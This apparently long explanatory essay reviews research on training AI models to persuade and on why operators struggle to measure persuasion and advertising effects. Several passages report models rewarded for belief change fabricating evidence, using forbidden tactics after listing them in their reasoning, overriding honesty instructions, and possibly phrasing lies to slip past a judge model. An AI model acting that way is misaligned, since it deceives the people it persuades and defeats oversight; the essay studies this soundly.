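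Success and dishonesty did not always rise together. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell by 29% with text feedback and by 15% with rejection fine-tuning, even though the posts became more popular. But posts encouraging unsafe behaviour rose by 40% with text feedback, and an operator who checked only for false statements would have missed this increase. Rejection fine-tuning made Qwen's sales pitches no more successful, yet misrepresentation rose by 57%, from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches.

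Campaign statements also became more populist. Both methods changed the description of one candidate from a "defender of our Constitution" to an opponent of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Many campaigns would call that good copywriting, and it isn't false in the way the silicone claim was. But it suggests that training a model to win votes will change its writing in more than one way its operator didn't ask for.

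### What happened with real people

The main human evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In its experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

The researchers tried two kinds of training for persuasion. The first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, but brought no detectable gain. The second used 56,283 conversations to train a separate reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This is gentler than what Wei and colleagues did, because the chatbot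 itself doesn't change and can only send replies it might have written anyway.

Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The shift a small Llama model produced in people's opinions rose from about 6 points to about 9 on a 100-point scale, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. Their drafts may have been too similar for the reward model's selection to make much difference.

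Prompting also helped. The most persuasive of the eight prompts was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts for storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values did less well. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than a point.

Most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

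| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Model imitates persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points, possibly chance | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 replaces GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The largest loss of accuracy in the table came from OpenAI's own post-training, which outsiders can't inspect, rather than from the researchers' efforts to increase persuasion. The prompt to use facts also reduced accuracy. With that prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts.

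Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that if an operator combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training, the chatbot would move people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. Inaccurate claims would therefore rise from about one per conversation to between six and seven, and accurate claims from about 5 to between 15 and 16.

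This makes it doubtful that falsehood persuaded them. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more false claims weren't more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. The UK AI Security Institute's account of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that models eventually run out of reliable facts when they have to keep supplying more. The prosecutor model may have run short of evidence in a similar way.

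Audiences are unlikely to keep a persuasive model honest, because they do little to discourage unreliable claims. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. Accuracy varied widely, with some AI models more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. A model can therefore be very persuasive without being unusually dishonest.

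### Simulated audiences and small models

Both training experiments used language models as the audience, and language models are poor stand-ins for people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models' judgements with online arguments in which the original poster had confirmed whether a reply changed their view, and found only slight agreement. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals.

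*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people in Britain who had read Reddit comments. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts, and the models couldn't rank the comments by how convincing people found them. The failure to rank matters most for training, because the audience in El and Zou's experiment had to rank messages.

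A model trained on a simulated audience learns what persuades the simulation. An invented official document might impress a juror model that overrates credibility but fail to persuade a sceptical voter. Conversely, if simulated listeners underrate emotional appeals, training on them may produce less guilt and fear than training on people would. Better simulations are possible. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a simulated listener that explicitly tracked its beliefs scored 81 for human likeness, close to a human reference of 80, while ordinary prompted models scored 64.

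Another reason for caution is that the models Wei and colleagues trained were tiny compared with those behind popular chatbots. A version with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern, but that is still small. A larger model contains more accurate information, so it might produce fewer fabrications. However, greater size doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than the much older GPT-3.5.

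Leading models also differ sharply in how often they make false claims when asked to persuade. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked four of them to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. False claims made up 3.6% of all claims by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory instead. The share was 41% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for xAI's Grok 4 and 89% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The experiment did not test what models learn from a reward, but it suggests that a developer's choices can matter more than a model's general ability.

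### Training a persuader to be honest

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. The simplest was to give the prosecutor model definitions of all 42 tactics and forbid the 11 bad ones. Another was to train it first on example games in which a model had used none of the forbidden tactics. Both reduced bad behaviour at the start, by as much as 45% for one model trained on examples from GPT-5.4-mini. Much of the improvement wore off once training for belief change began. The models sometimes listed the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning just before using them.

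Teaching the models to recognise fabrications didn't work either. They became almost perfect at spotting invented claims but used bad tactics about as often as before, because the reward gave them no incentive to apply what they had learned.

Changing the reward worked better. The new version was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\,n,$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's first and last beliefs, $r_f$ is the formatting score and $n$ is the number of different forbidden tactics in the game. Leave the formatting aside, and suppose an honest argument takes the stubborn juror from 0.1 to 0.5, which earns 0.4. If an invented witness would take the juror to 0.7, lying earns 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and honesty pays better. If the witness would take the juror to 0.9, lying earns 0.5 and is still worth it. The formula also counts kinds of tactic and not individual lies, so a second invented witness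 costs nothing extra. That may be part of the reason why the penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion.

After 200 steps with the penalty, the two models used 57% and 55% fewer forbidden tactics than at the start. The belief shifts they produced grew by only 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% under the original reward and a plainer prompt. The best compromise combined the penalty with clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini, cutting forbidden tactics by 72% and 60% while belief shifts grew by 31% and 49%.

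The same Qwen model played the juror and judged which tactics were forbidden. A prosecutor model could in principle learn to phrase its lies so that this judge missed them. People who reviewed 30 of the games, including some played by models trained with the penalty, agreed with 95% of the judge's decisions. That is reassuring, though 30 games is a small sample.

A penalty on false statements also leaves room for misleading people with true ones. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, dealt with this by penalising false beliefs. In their game a seller model tries to get a buyer model to visit a house, and the penalty depends on how much further from the truth the buyer's beliefs end up. A seller that doesn't mention a missing garage can lose points without saying anything untrue. The trained model scored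 0.11 on this measure, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary version of the same model. It also scored lower on the sales task, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

Abdulhai and colleagues say this didn't significantly reduce performance. Scores did vary a lot between conversations, but a seller would probably notice losing a quarter of their results. The method also requires knowing the relevant facts in advance. The researchers knew five facts about each house, but there is no agreed list of facts that settles what a voter should think about immigration.

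Costello and colleagues tested a much simpler remedy on people, which was to tell the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Without the instruction, ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. With the instruction, the increase dropped to 4.6 points, while the decrease barely changed, at 11.0. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory. In the others, it still persuaded some people by arranging true facts to suggest a false conclusion.

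The instruction to be honest worked here, but the one in the courtroom game did not. This is probably because GPT-4o received its instruction without any further training, while the prosecutor models were rewarded for ignoring theirs over 100 training steps. An operator that writes "be truthful" into a system prompt and then trains the model to change beliefs should expect the training to override the instruction.

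### Optimising harder after a failure

If a campaign's chatbot has persuaded hardly anyone, whether more training would help depends on why it failed. For the campaign in which only 1.7% of voters responded, the estimated average effect on everyone targeted was about 0.006 standard deviations. Making the chatbot 50% more persuasive would raise this to 0.009, while doubling the number of replies would raise it to 0.012.

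More training carries the most risk when people replied but weren't convinced, which is also when it looks like the obvious answer. The campaign would want to train the model on sceptical voters, since those are the ones it failed to persuade. It would probably simulate them, because collecting tens of thousands of real conversations is slow and expensive. This setup is close to the stubborn-juror experiment, which produced the most fabrication. The campaign would see the simulated voters change their minds and could easily conclude that it had solved the problem.

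Newer methods can increase the pressure. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a system that checks a simulated listener's beliefs during the conversation, so that training can reward individual steps as well as the final result. This worked much better than rewarding only the final result, and the gains carried over to simulated listeners not used in training. Finer feedback helps training identify which message changed the listener's mind. Unless the reward also depends on truthfulness, training will also credit persuasive fabrications more precisely.

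An operator who already uses a leading commercial model seems to have less to gain from a reward model, judging by the 0.63 points it added in the 2025 experiments. Rewriting the prompt to ask for facts takes almost no work and may do more, but somebody would have to check them. Prompting may also be the only choice for some campaigns. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign statements, OpenAI's training service rejected the job because it concerned elections. Anyone can still train a model with downloadable weights, as El and Zou did with Qwen and Llama.

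Requiring honesty makes some operators' chatbots less persuasive than others'. A health agency correcting a false rumour could tell its chatbot to use only accurate claims and lose little, if the results on conspiracy theories carry over. An operator whose case is mostly false would lose more than half of its persuasive effect, so it has the strongest reason to leave the instruction out. Sellers with a decent product and a few weak points fall in between. For them, an invented silicone case might win a sale but later lead to a refund or a complaint under American consumer protection law.

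Checking the accuracy of a model's claims is fairly easy. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. An operator could run the same check on a few hundred conversations before and after each round of training to see whether a higher persuasion score had come with more made-up claims.

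## Why operators often cannot tell that persuasion has failed

Operators will find it much harder to check whether a chatbot changed anyone's mind than whether its claims are true, because they can't observe what a voter would have thought without the chatbot. Even a well-run experiment can miss a small but valuable effect. Advertisers have had this problem for decades, and economists have measured how badly they handle it, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary advertising.

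### How many people a test needs

Suppose a campaign lets its chatbot talk to one random group of voters, leaves a second group alone and asks both how they will vote. The groups will differ slightly by luck even if the chatbot does nothing, so the campaign needs enough people for a real effect to stand out. With two groups of equal size, each needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

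people. Here $\delta$ is the effect the campaign wants to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The two $z$ terms depend on how much risk of error the campaign accepts. Most researchers accept a 5% false-positive rate, which is the chance of finding an effect when there is none. They also want 80% power, which is the chance of finding an effect of size $\delta$ if it exists. Those choices make the terms 1.96 and 0.84.

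If the vote splits about evenly, $\sigma^2$ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. To detect a shift of one percentage point, the campaign needs

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times 0.25}{0.01^2} \approx 39{,}000$$

people in each group. An effect of 21 percentage points, like that of the overt conversation about basic income, needs only about 90. The formula squares the effect, so an effect 21 times smaller takes 441 times as many people. A lecture hall of volunteers is enough to detect the largest effects seen in experiments, but a campaign hoping for a point or two needs the population of a town.

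Poor reach makes an effect much harder to detect. If a campaign gets a 1.7% reply rate and changes only 357 minds among 100,000 voters, the average effect is 0.357 percentage points. Detecting an effect that small takes about 308,000 people in each of the treatment and comparison groups. Even if the campaign had held back another 100,000 voters for comparison, it would probably have missed the effect. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (2018) builds reach into its sample-size calculations for this reason.

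The campaign could solve part of the problem by texting both groups the same opening message, then giving one group the persuasive chatbot and the other a chatbot that talks about the weather. It would compare only the people who replied, so to detect a 21-point effect it would need about 90 replies per group, or roughly 5,300 texts per group at the same reply rate. Advertisers do something similar when they show the comparison group a charity ad. The campaign would still have to persuade the people who replied to answer a survey, since it can't see their ballots.

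Operators also dislike withholding their persuasion from a comparison group, which a test requires. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) explains that a firm that thinks its ad is profitable sees not showing it to the comparison group as lost sales. The surer an operator is that its persuasion works, the more it expects to lose by testing it. Few campaign managers would be happy to leave 39,000 voters uncontacted three weeks before an election.

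### What one disappointing test teaches

Suppose the campaign can spare only 6,250 voters for each group, and its chatbot would truly add one percentage point. By the same formula, the test has 20% power, so it would miss the effect four times out of five.

A manager who thought beforehand that the chatbot had a 50% chance of working should barely change their mind after a null result (a test that finds no detectable effect). If the chatbot works, a null result comes up 80% of the time. If it doesn't, a null result comes up 95% of the time. The chance that it works is now

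$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.46.$$

A manager who started out 50% sure would still be about 30% sure after five null results in a row, and one who started out 90% sure would still be 88% sure after one. But with 80% power, a single null result would lower the first manager's confidence to 17%.

So a manager who keeps using a chatbot after a failed test may be reasoning well. The mistake came earlier, in running a test too small to be conclusive, or in assuming the chatbot worked unless a small test proved it useless.

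Small tests also exaggerate the successes. In the test with 6,250 people per group, the true effect is 1 point, but a result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is at least 1.75 points, so the test succeeds only when chance inflates the result. An operator that runs many tests of this size and remembers only the successes will expect at least 1.75 times the true effect.

### Looking for 35 cents

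Sales are even noisier than votes. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online advertising experiments by large American retailers and brokerages. Most reached millions of customers, and together they cost $2.8 million, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a firm that estimated a 20% profit couldn't rule out a 30% loss or a 70% profit.

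An earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), shows why returns are so hard to measure. A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per customer. If half of each sale is gross profit, the ads had to bring in 35 cents in extra sales per customer to earn a 25% return. Customers spent an average of $7 during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot.

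By the sample-size formula, a retailer needs about 720,000 people in each group to detect those 35 cents. A test of that size would only show that the ads had some effect. The campaign breaks even at 28 cents, so distinguishing a 25% return from a zero return requires detecting a difference of 7 cents, which takes 18 million people in each group.

Ten of the 25 experiments were large enough to show reliably whether profitable ads had any effect. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10% return. Lewis and Rao also imagined an ideal Super Bowl experiment that randomly assigned each viewer to see the ad or not. They calculated that no company with a 50% gross margin could be both rich enough to buy the ad and small enough to detect a 5% return on it.

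These were established firms with large and erratic sales. Advertising for a new product that hardly anyone buys would be easier to test, because any jump in sales would stand out. Lewis and Rao say their results may not apply to small firms.

Cheap AI makes persuasion harder to measure because a smaller effect is enough to cover the cost, and smaller effects are harder to detect. If AI cut the same retailer's cost from 14 cents a customer to 1.4 cents, the retailer would break even on 2.8 cents of extra sales instead of 28. The number of people needed to detect a break-even effect would rise from about 1.1 million per group to about 112 million. AI doesn't make ordinary ads ten times cheaper, because most of their cost is the space. But a company adding a paragraph to its own assistant's instructions pays almost nothing for space, so it could keep up a covert campaign without ever knowing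 whether it was worth even that small cost.

Firms with little evidence about what works tend to follow their habits. Lewis and Rao found that E*Trade, an online broker, spent 12.63% of its revenue on advertising, about seven times the share TD Ameritrade spent, although the two had similar businesses and reported identical gross margins. This difference is what we would expect if neither firm knew what effect its advertising had, though there may have been good reasons for it.

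### Customers who were coming anyway

Many operators skip the experiment and count the sales that follow an ad, a method called attribution. A common version, last-click attribution, credits a sale to the last ad the customer clicked. Attribution suffers from selection bias because the people who see or click an ad were often already more likely to buy.

Even slight targeting can create a difference between viewers and non-viewers that is far larger than the effect of an ad. Lewis and Rao consider an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 in profit from each extra customer. It pays for itself if it wins over one viewer in 6,000. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, the difference between the two groups will be about 600 times the effect of the ad. Yet in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2008, the president of comScore,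 a company that measures online audiences, recommended comparing people who had seen ads with people who hadn't, and reported a 300% improvement among those who had.

In the best-known case, eBay paid search engines to show its ad to people who had typed in its name, as in "eBay shoes". The ads were cheap and people often clicked on them, so they looked like a great success. In spring 2012, eBay switched them off for several weeks in an experiment that Blake, Nosko and Tadelis published in 2015. Traffic hardly changed, because people who wanted eBay clicked on the free link instead.

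Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, show roughly how large the error is for ads like these. When no competitor is advertising, a naive comparison suggests that an ad on a firm's own name raises the chance of a click through to its site by 40 percentage points, but the true figure is 1.4 points. The ads are worth more when a rival might take the top spot, because a rival there would draw away about 18 percentage points of the clicks.

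eBay's researchers also tested ads on searches that didn't mention the company, by switching them off in randomly chosen regions. As Lewis and Rao report from the 2013 version of the study, the best estimate was a loss of 68% of the money spent. But the confidence interval stretched up to a 16% profit, so even an experiment costing tens of millions of dollars couldn't quite prove that those ads lost money.

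Better statistical methods don't fix attribution. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 large Facebook experiments without using their randomised comparison groups, to test whether other data could recover the right answers. The data showed who had seen the ads and included more than 5,000 facts about each user. One method matched people who saw the ad with similar people who didn't, and the other was a newer machine-learning method. The table shows the median increase attributed to the ads under each approach.

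| What people did | Randomised experiment | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Put an item in a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Bought something | 5% | 24% | 64% |

If ads raised a product's sales by 5%, from 1,000 to 1,050, they caused 50 of those sales. An analyst using a method that put the rise at 24% would attribute about 200 of the 1,050 to the ads. Moakler works for Meta, Facebook's owner, which makes the result more believable, because the correct figures make Meta's ads look less effective than the usual methods do.

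The auction that decides who sees an ad makes it hard to tell whether the ad worked. Facebook favours users it predicts will respond, and it doesn't keep the data behind those predictions in enough detail for anyone to correct for this selection later. Gordon and colleagues doubt that advertisers or outside measurement firms could do better, since they have less data.

Chatbot conversations also select for people who already agree. Suppose half of voters support a ballot measure and a campaign's chatbot texts voters at random. Supporters are more likely to reply, and opponents tend to quit early, so 65% of those who finish the conversation support the measure. The campaign can easily mistake this for a 15-point gain, even if the chatbot persuaded nobody. It will also have hundreds of transcripts that end with voters agreeing with the chatbot, and a busy manager will find these more convincing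 than a confidence interval.

Bad measurement doesn't always lead to bad decisions. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) compared last-click attribution with 2,226 experiments on Meta's platforms. Attribution explained only 19% of the variation in how many extra sales or other actions a dollar of advertising produced. But campaign decisions based on attribution disagreed with those based on the experiments in only 12% to 20% of cases. A firm deciding whether to repeat a campaign only needs to know whether the return is above some minimum, and a poor measure is often accurate enough for that. It is much less useful for deciding how much to spend.

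### Television advertising for 288 brands

Firms can keep making the same mistake for years. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) studied television advertising for 288 brands of packaged consumer goods sold in American shops. Advertisers buy as much as 80% of their television time in bulk and well in advance, so the exact week when an ad runs in a given city depends partly on which slots happen to be free. The researchers used this variation in place of an experiment. They compared sales in the same stores when a brand was advertising more or less than usual, adjusting for season, prices and national trends.

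For the median brand, 10% more advertising raised sales by about 0.1%. Two thirds of the estimates were too small to distinguish from zero. If a brand keeps 30% of the shop price as its margin, the typical week of advertising lost 88 cents of every dollar spent on it, and more than 80% of brands would have made more money by skipping a week.

This doesn't mean that most brands should stop advertising. Compared with never advertising, the brands' full schedules made money for about a third of them. But only 12% clearly made money and 30% clearly lost it, and for the rest the answer could go either way. Some brands may also want something other than sales. The method assumes that firms don't time their ads to brief local rises in demand, though the results held up under many changes to the method.

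Shapiro and colleagues used data that firms can buy themselves, so the brands probably didn't know anything the researchers didn't. The researchers suggest several reasons why the brands kept spending. Managers and consultants may overstate results because they fear for their jobs. They may also sincerely believe that advertising works, since earlier reviews of published studies reported average effects more than six times as large as those Shapiro and colleagues found. And firms may have fooled themselves with the kind of biased comparison that made eBay's ads look more effective than they were.

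### Who writes the report

An operator usually learns whether its persuasion worked from someone who gains if it did. Suppose an agency earns 10% of a client's $5 million advertising budget. If it reports that half of the ads do nothing and the client cuts them, the agency loses $250,000 a year. If it compares 20 useless ads with a control group, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work by luck, and the agency can present that one to the client without lying.

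Lewis and Rao describe a company's media buyer, the employee who buys advertising space, whose bonus depends on how well the boss thinks the campaign went. The buyer reports good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. A sensible boss will discount the reports, but this makes it hard for an honest buyer to prove a real success. Because estimates of a campaign's effect are so uncertain, a buyer can also change the statistical method until a better number comes out, and few people have the time or motive to check.

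Platforms have the strongest position because they sell the ads, choose who sees them and count the results. Rijo's *Only 9% of brands say they excel at unified measurement, Winterberry finds* (2026) describes a survey of 121 senior American marketers, 93% of whom used the platforms' own reports. Lifesight, which sells a rival kind of measurement, paid for the survey, but the figure is plausible because those reports come free with the ads.

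A change in how a platform counts sales can raise the reported total even if the ads persuade no additional customers. According to Rijo's *Meta Pixel counts more sales from Nov 12* (2026), Meta was due to turn on by default, on 12 November 2026, a new counting method that would record more sales. The additional sales may well be real ones that the old method missed, but a shop that began using AI-written ads that week could easily attribute the increase to the AI.

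Samujjal Purkayastha, a former product manager at Meta, told a London employment tribunal in August 2025 that the company had inflated the return on its Shops ads by 17% to 19%. According to PPC Land's *Former Meta employee alleges artificial ROAS inflation for Shops ads*, he said that Meta had counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue without telling advertisers that it calculated the figure differently. Mumbrella's *'A crack in the wall'* reports that Meta rejects the allegations. Even if he is right, an error of 19% is small compared with the errors Gordon and colleagues found in methods that nobody considers dishonest.

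AI-run advertising gives platforms still more of the work. In *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked* (Rijo, 2026), Liz DeAngelis of the agency Brainlabs argues that Meta's AI may improve an advertiser's results while Meta keeps what the AI learns. Brainlabs has its own reason to worry, since this AI would replace work that agencies are paid to do. But a brand that sees only rising sales can't tell whether the AI wrote a more persuasive ad or found people who were already about to buy.

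Tests that compare two ads also have this weakness. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms and found that the two versions of an ad reached different kinds of people. This happens by design, because Meta's system shows each version to the people it predicts will respond. If a shoe company tests a picture of a marathon against a picture of a dog walker, the marathon picture may go to keen runners and win because they buy more shoes. The company could then wrongly conclude that the marathon picture is more persuasive. Advertisers can reduce the problem by changing the settings, but they can't be sure of removing it.

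Independent rules are coming slowly. The Media Rating Council, the American body that audits audience measurement, checks measurement firms' use of AI under its existing rules. It plans to publish a draft of its first AI-specific standards in early 2027, according to Rijo's *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (2026).

### Honest mistakes and convenient ones

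Outsiders can't easily tell whether an operator is uncertain or is avoiding the evidence. Most brands in the television study advertised too much, whereas if they had been guessing, about as many should have advertised too little. Managers protecting their budgets could produce this pattern, but so could a sincere belief across the industry that advertising works.

How firms act when they can easily find out is a better clue. The *Harvard Business Review* had reported the eBay result by March 2013, and any firm could repeat the test by pausing its ads for a few weeks, with no programming. Rao and Simonov used Bing records to see how roughly a thousand firms reacted. Among firms in eBay's position, with no rivals advertising on their names, 11% stopped buying the ads. The researchers found no increase in the sudden pauses and restarts that an experiment would produce.

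Many of these firms already had the data to tell whether their ads worked. Of 395 that faced little competition, 72% had sharply changed their advertising at least once in the five years of data, which gave them enough variation to estimate the ads' effect. Rao and Simonov made these estimates and found no relationship between how well a firm's ads worked and how much it advertised later.

Statistical noise can't easily explain this, since some of the estimates were quite precise. Rao and Simonov think a conflict of interest is one possible reason. A marketing manager who runs the test might reveal years of waste and lose part of the budget, while a finance director would be glad to learn of the waste. But the pauses may also have been accidents, such as a budget running out, that nobody thought to analyse. Neglect explains the data about as well as self-interest does, and the two probably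 work together, since people seldom look for results that can only harm them.

A campaign that is honestly uncertain whether its persuasive AI works needs a bigger or better-designed test. But if the contractor running the chatbot also grades it, a bigger test will just give the contractor more results to choose from. The campaign would do better to have someone else design the test and to agree beforehand which result will count.

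### Operators that do find out

Some operators measure well and act on the results. eBay stopped advertising on its own name and saved more than $50 million a year. Only 11% of similar firms followed, but they gave up a common practice after reading about eBay's experiment. Some of the others may have had good reasons to continue, such as keeping rivals away.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an online retailer's test of AI-written product titles for its Google ads. The new titles got 7.7% fewer views and 10.3% fewer clicks, with no significant change in sales. Without a comparison group, the retailer might have blamed the drop on a slow month. The researchers attribute the lack of a sales gain to the model not being trained on knowledge of online retail. That may be right, but an operator can easily treat any failed test this way, as a reason to train the model more.

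Good tools for testing whether persuasion works already exist. Meta offers randomised Lift tests, which compare people who can see an ad with people who can't. Burtch and colleagues checked 3,204 of these tests and found that the two audiences did not differ meaningfully. Most of these researchers work for Meta and own its stock, but they also published less favourable results for A/B tests. A firm can also learn from other firms' tests. The 2023 study of 2,226 experiments used them to train a model that predicts a new campaign's results. The model explained 88% of the variation in results, compared with 19% for last-click attribution.

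Pooling like this needs many experiments, and the companies that have them are mostly those that sell the ads. For instance, Amazon combines randomised tests with machine learning to divide the credit for each sale among the ads a shopper saw. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) defends this on the grounds that experiments give the true effect but are often too noisy to use alone. That is a fair description of the problem, but the approach leaves advertisers relying on Amazon to measure how well its own ads work.

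The largest AI companies have enough users to detect small changes in belief. A company whose chatbot has a billion weekly users could assign 39,000 of them to each of two versions in a morning, ask them all a question about their beliefs and detect a difference of one percentage point. But the measures OpenAI lists for its A/B tests don't include what users believe.

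## When continuing after a failure pays

An operator that runs a good test and learns that its chatbot persuaded hardly anyone may still have sound reasons to try again. A rare success might make up for many failures, the operator might lose customers to a rival if it stops, and a failed version can help it build a better one. Managers may also continue, less defensibly, because they made the original decision and don't want to have been wrong.

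### Many cheap attempts

Suppose a company pays $10,000 each time it tries a new AI sales campaign, and each attempt has a 5% chance of earning $300,000. The expected profit per attempt is

$$0.05 \times 300{,}000 - 10{,}000 = 5{,}000,$$

although 95% of attempts fail. If the company makes twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

That leaves a 36% chance of failing twenty times in a row and losing $200,000. A company that did so would look foolish even if it had judged the odds correctly.

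If an attempt costs $10,000 and a success earns $300,000, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above about 3.3%. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the threshold falls to 0.33%, and the company can profit from ideas that fail 99% of the time. So we should expect more failures as AI gets cheaper, even from operators who choose sensibly.

Lower costs also justify accepting more failures before quitting. Say the company is 90% sure that its method has a 5% chance of working each time, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it never works. Every failure makes it a little more likely that the method never works. The next attempt has a negative expected profit after 30 failures in a row if each attempt costs $10,000, and after 95 if each costs $1,000.

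How much AI lowers the cost of an attempt depends on what the operator was paying for. The political scientist David Lazer, quoted in AlterNet's *Political operatives are weaponizing a new tool that could reshape elections forever*, compares AI to doubling or tripling the number of consultants, or much more. That helps a campaign that needs many scripts quickly, but the campaign still has to find people to read them.

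Simon's estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74 comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). The researchers ran Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents to run the model, so free AI would have cut the cost by only about 1%.

The 64% figure also depends on the attempts failing for different reasons. If all twenty scripts fail because voters ignore texts from unknown numbers, the twenty-first will fail too. In the extreme case, where the attempts all succeed or all fail, the chance of any success is only 5%, and the company should quit after the first failure. AI makes it easy to rewrite a script a hundred times, but all hundred versions will have the same weakness. The campaign would probably learn more by trying one script door to door.

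The rare successes also have to be very large. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) describes earlier work on how a company should divide its users among A/B tests. If a few ideas are far better than the rest, the company should run many small tests, even though each would miss modest improvements. If the ideas are closer in value and users are scarce, it should put all its users into one test.

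Persuasiveness doesn't seem to vary enormously. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the best combination of model, prompt and training was an estimated 1.7 times as persuasive as the average version. Reach varies much more, since one video can get thousands of times as many views as another. An operator hoping for a huge success is therefore relying mostly on reach, and a more persuasive model won't do much to improve the chance of reaching a wide audience.

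### When a rival has one too

If two shops each make $100,000 in profit a year and only one buys a $10,000 AI sales assistant, that shop takes $20,000 of profit from the other. If both buy one, neither takes profit from the other, and each has spent $10,000 for no gain.

| | Shop B abstains | Shop B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A abstains** | A: $100,000, B: $100,000 | A: $80,000, B: $110,000 |
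| **Shop A deploys** | A: $110,000, B: $80,000 | A: $90,000, B: $90,000 |

Shop A makes $10,000 more by deploying, whatever shop B does, and the same is true for B. So both deploy and make $90,000 each, though they would make $100,000 each if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Once both shops have an assistant, an owner who switches it off loses another $10,000. The owner could easily miss this and conclude that the assistant doesn't work, because neither shop has gained any customers. Similarly, search ads on a firm's own name bring in few extra visitors unless a rival is bidding for the top spot.

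Competition is not a reason to keep an assistant that persuades hardly anyone. If the assistant shifted only $5,000 of profit, each shop would be better off without one, whatever the other shop did. An operator who says "our competitors all have this" still needs evidence that the competitors' assistants take customers away.

The example also assumes that persuasion only moves customers between shops. If the assistants help people find things they like, total sales may grow and both shops can gain. Bittlingmayer's *Advertising* reports that most economists now side most of the time with advertising's defenders, who argue that it promotes competition and informs consumers cheaply. But *Moloch's Bargain* found that competing for customers can make assistants less truthful.

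The United States ban on television advertising for cigarettes, passed in 1970, is a real test of what happens when such a contest stops, because it applied to every firm at once. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that the firms competed less afterwards. This suggests that they had been using the advertising to compete for customers, and that ending such a contest can benefit firms more than their customers.

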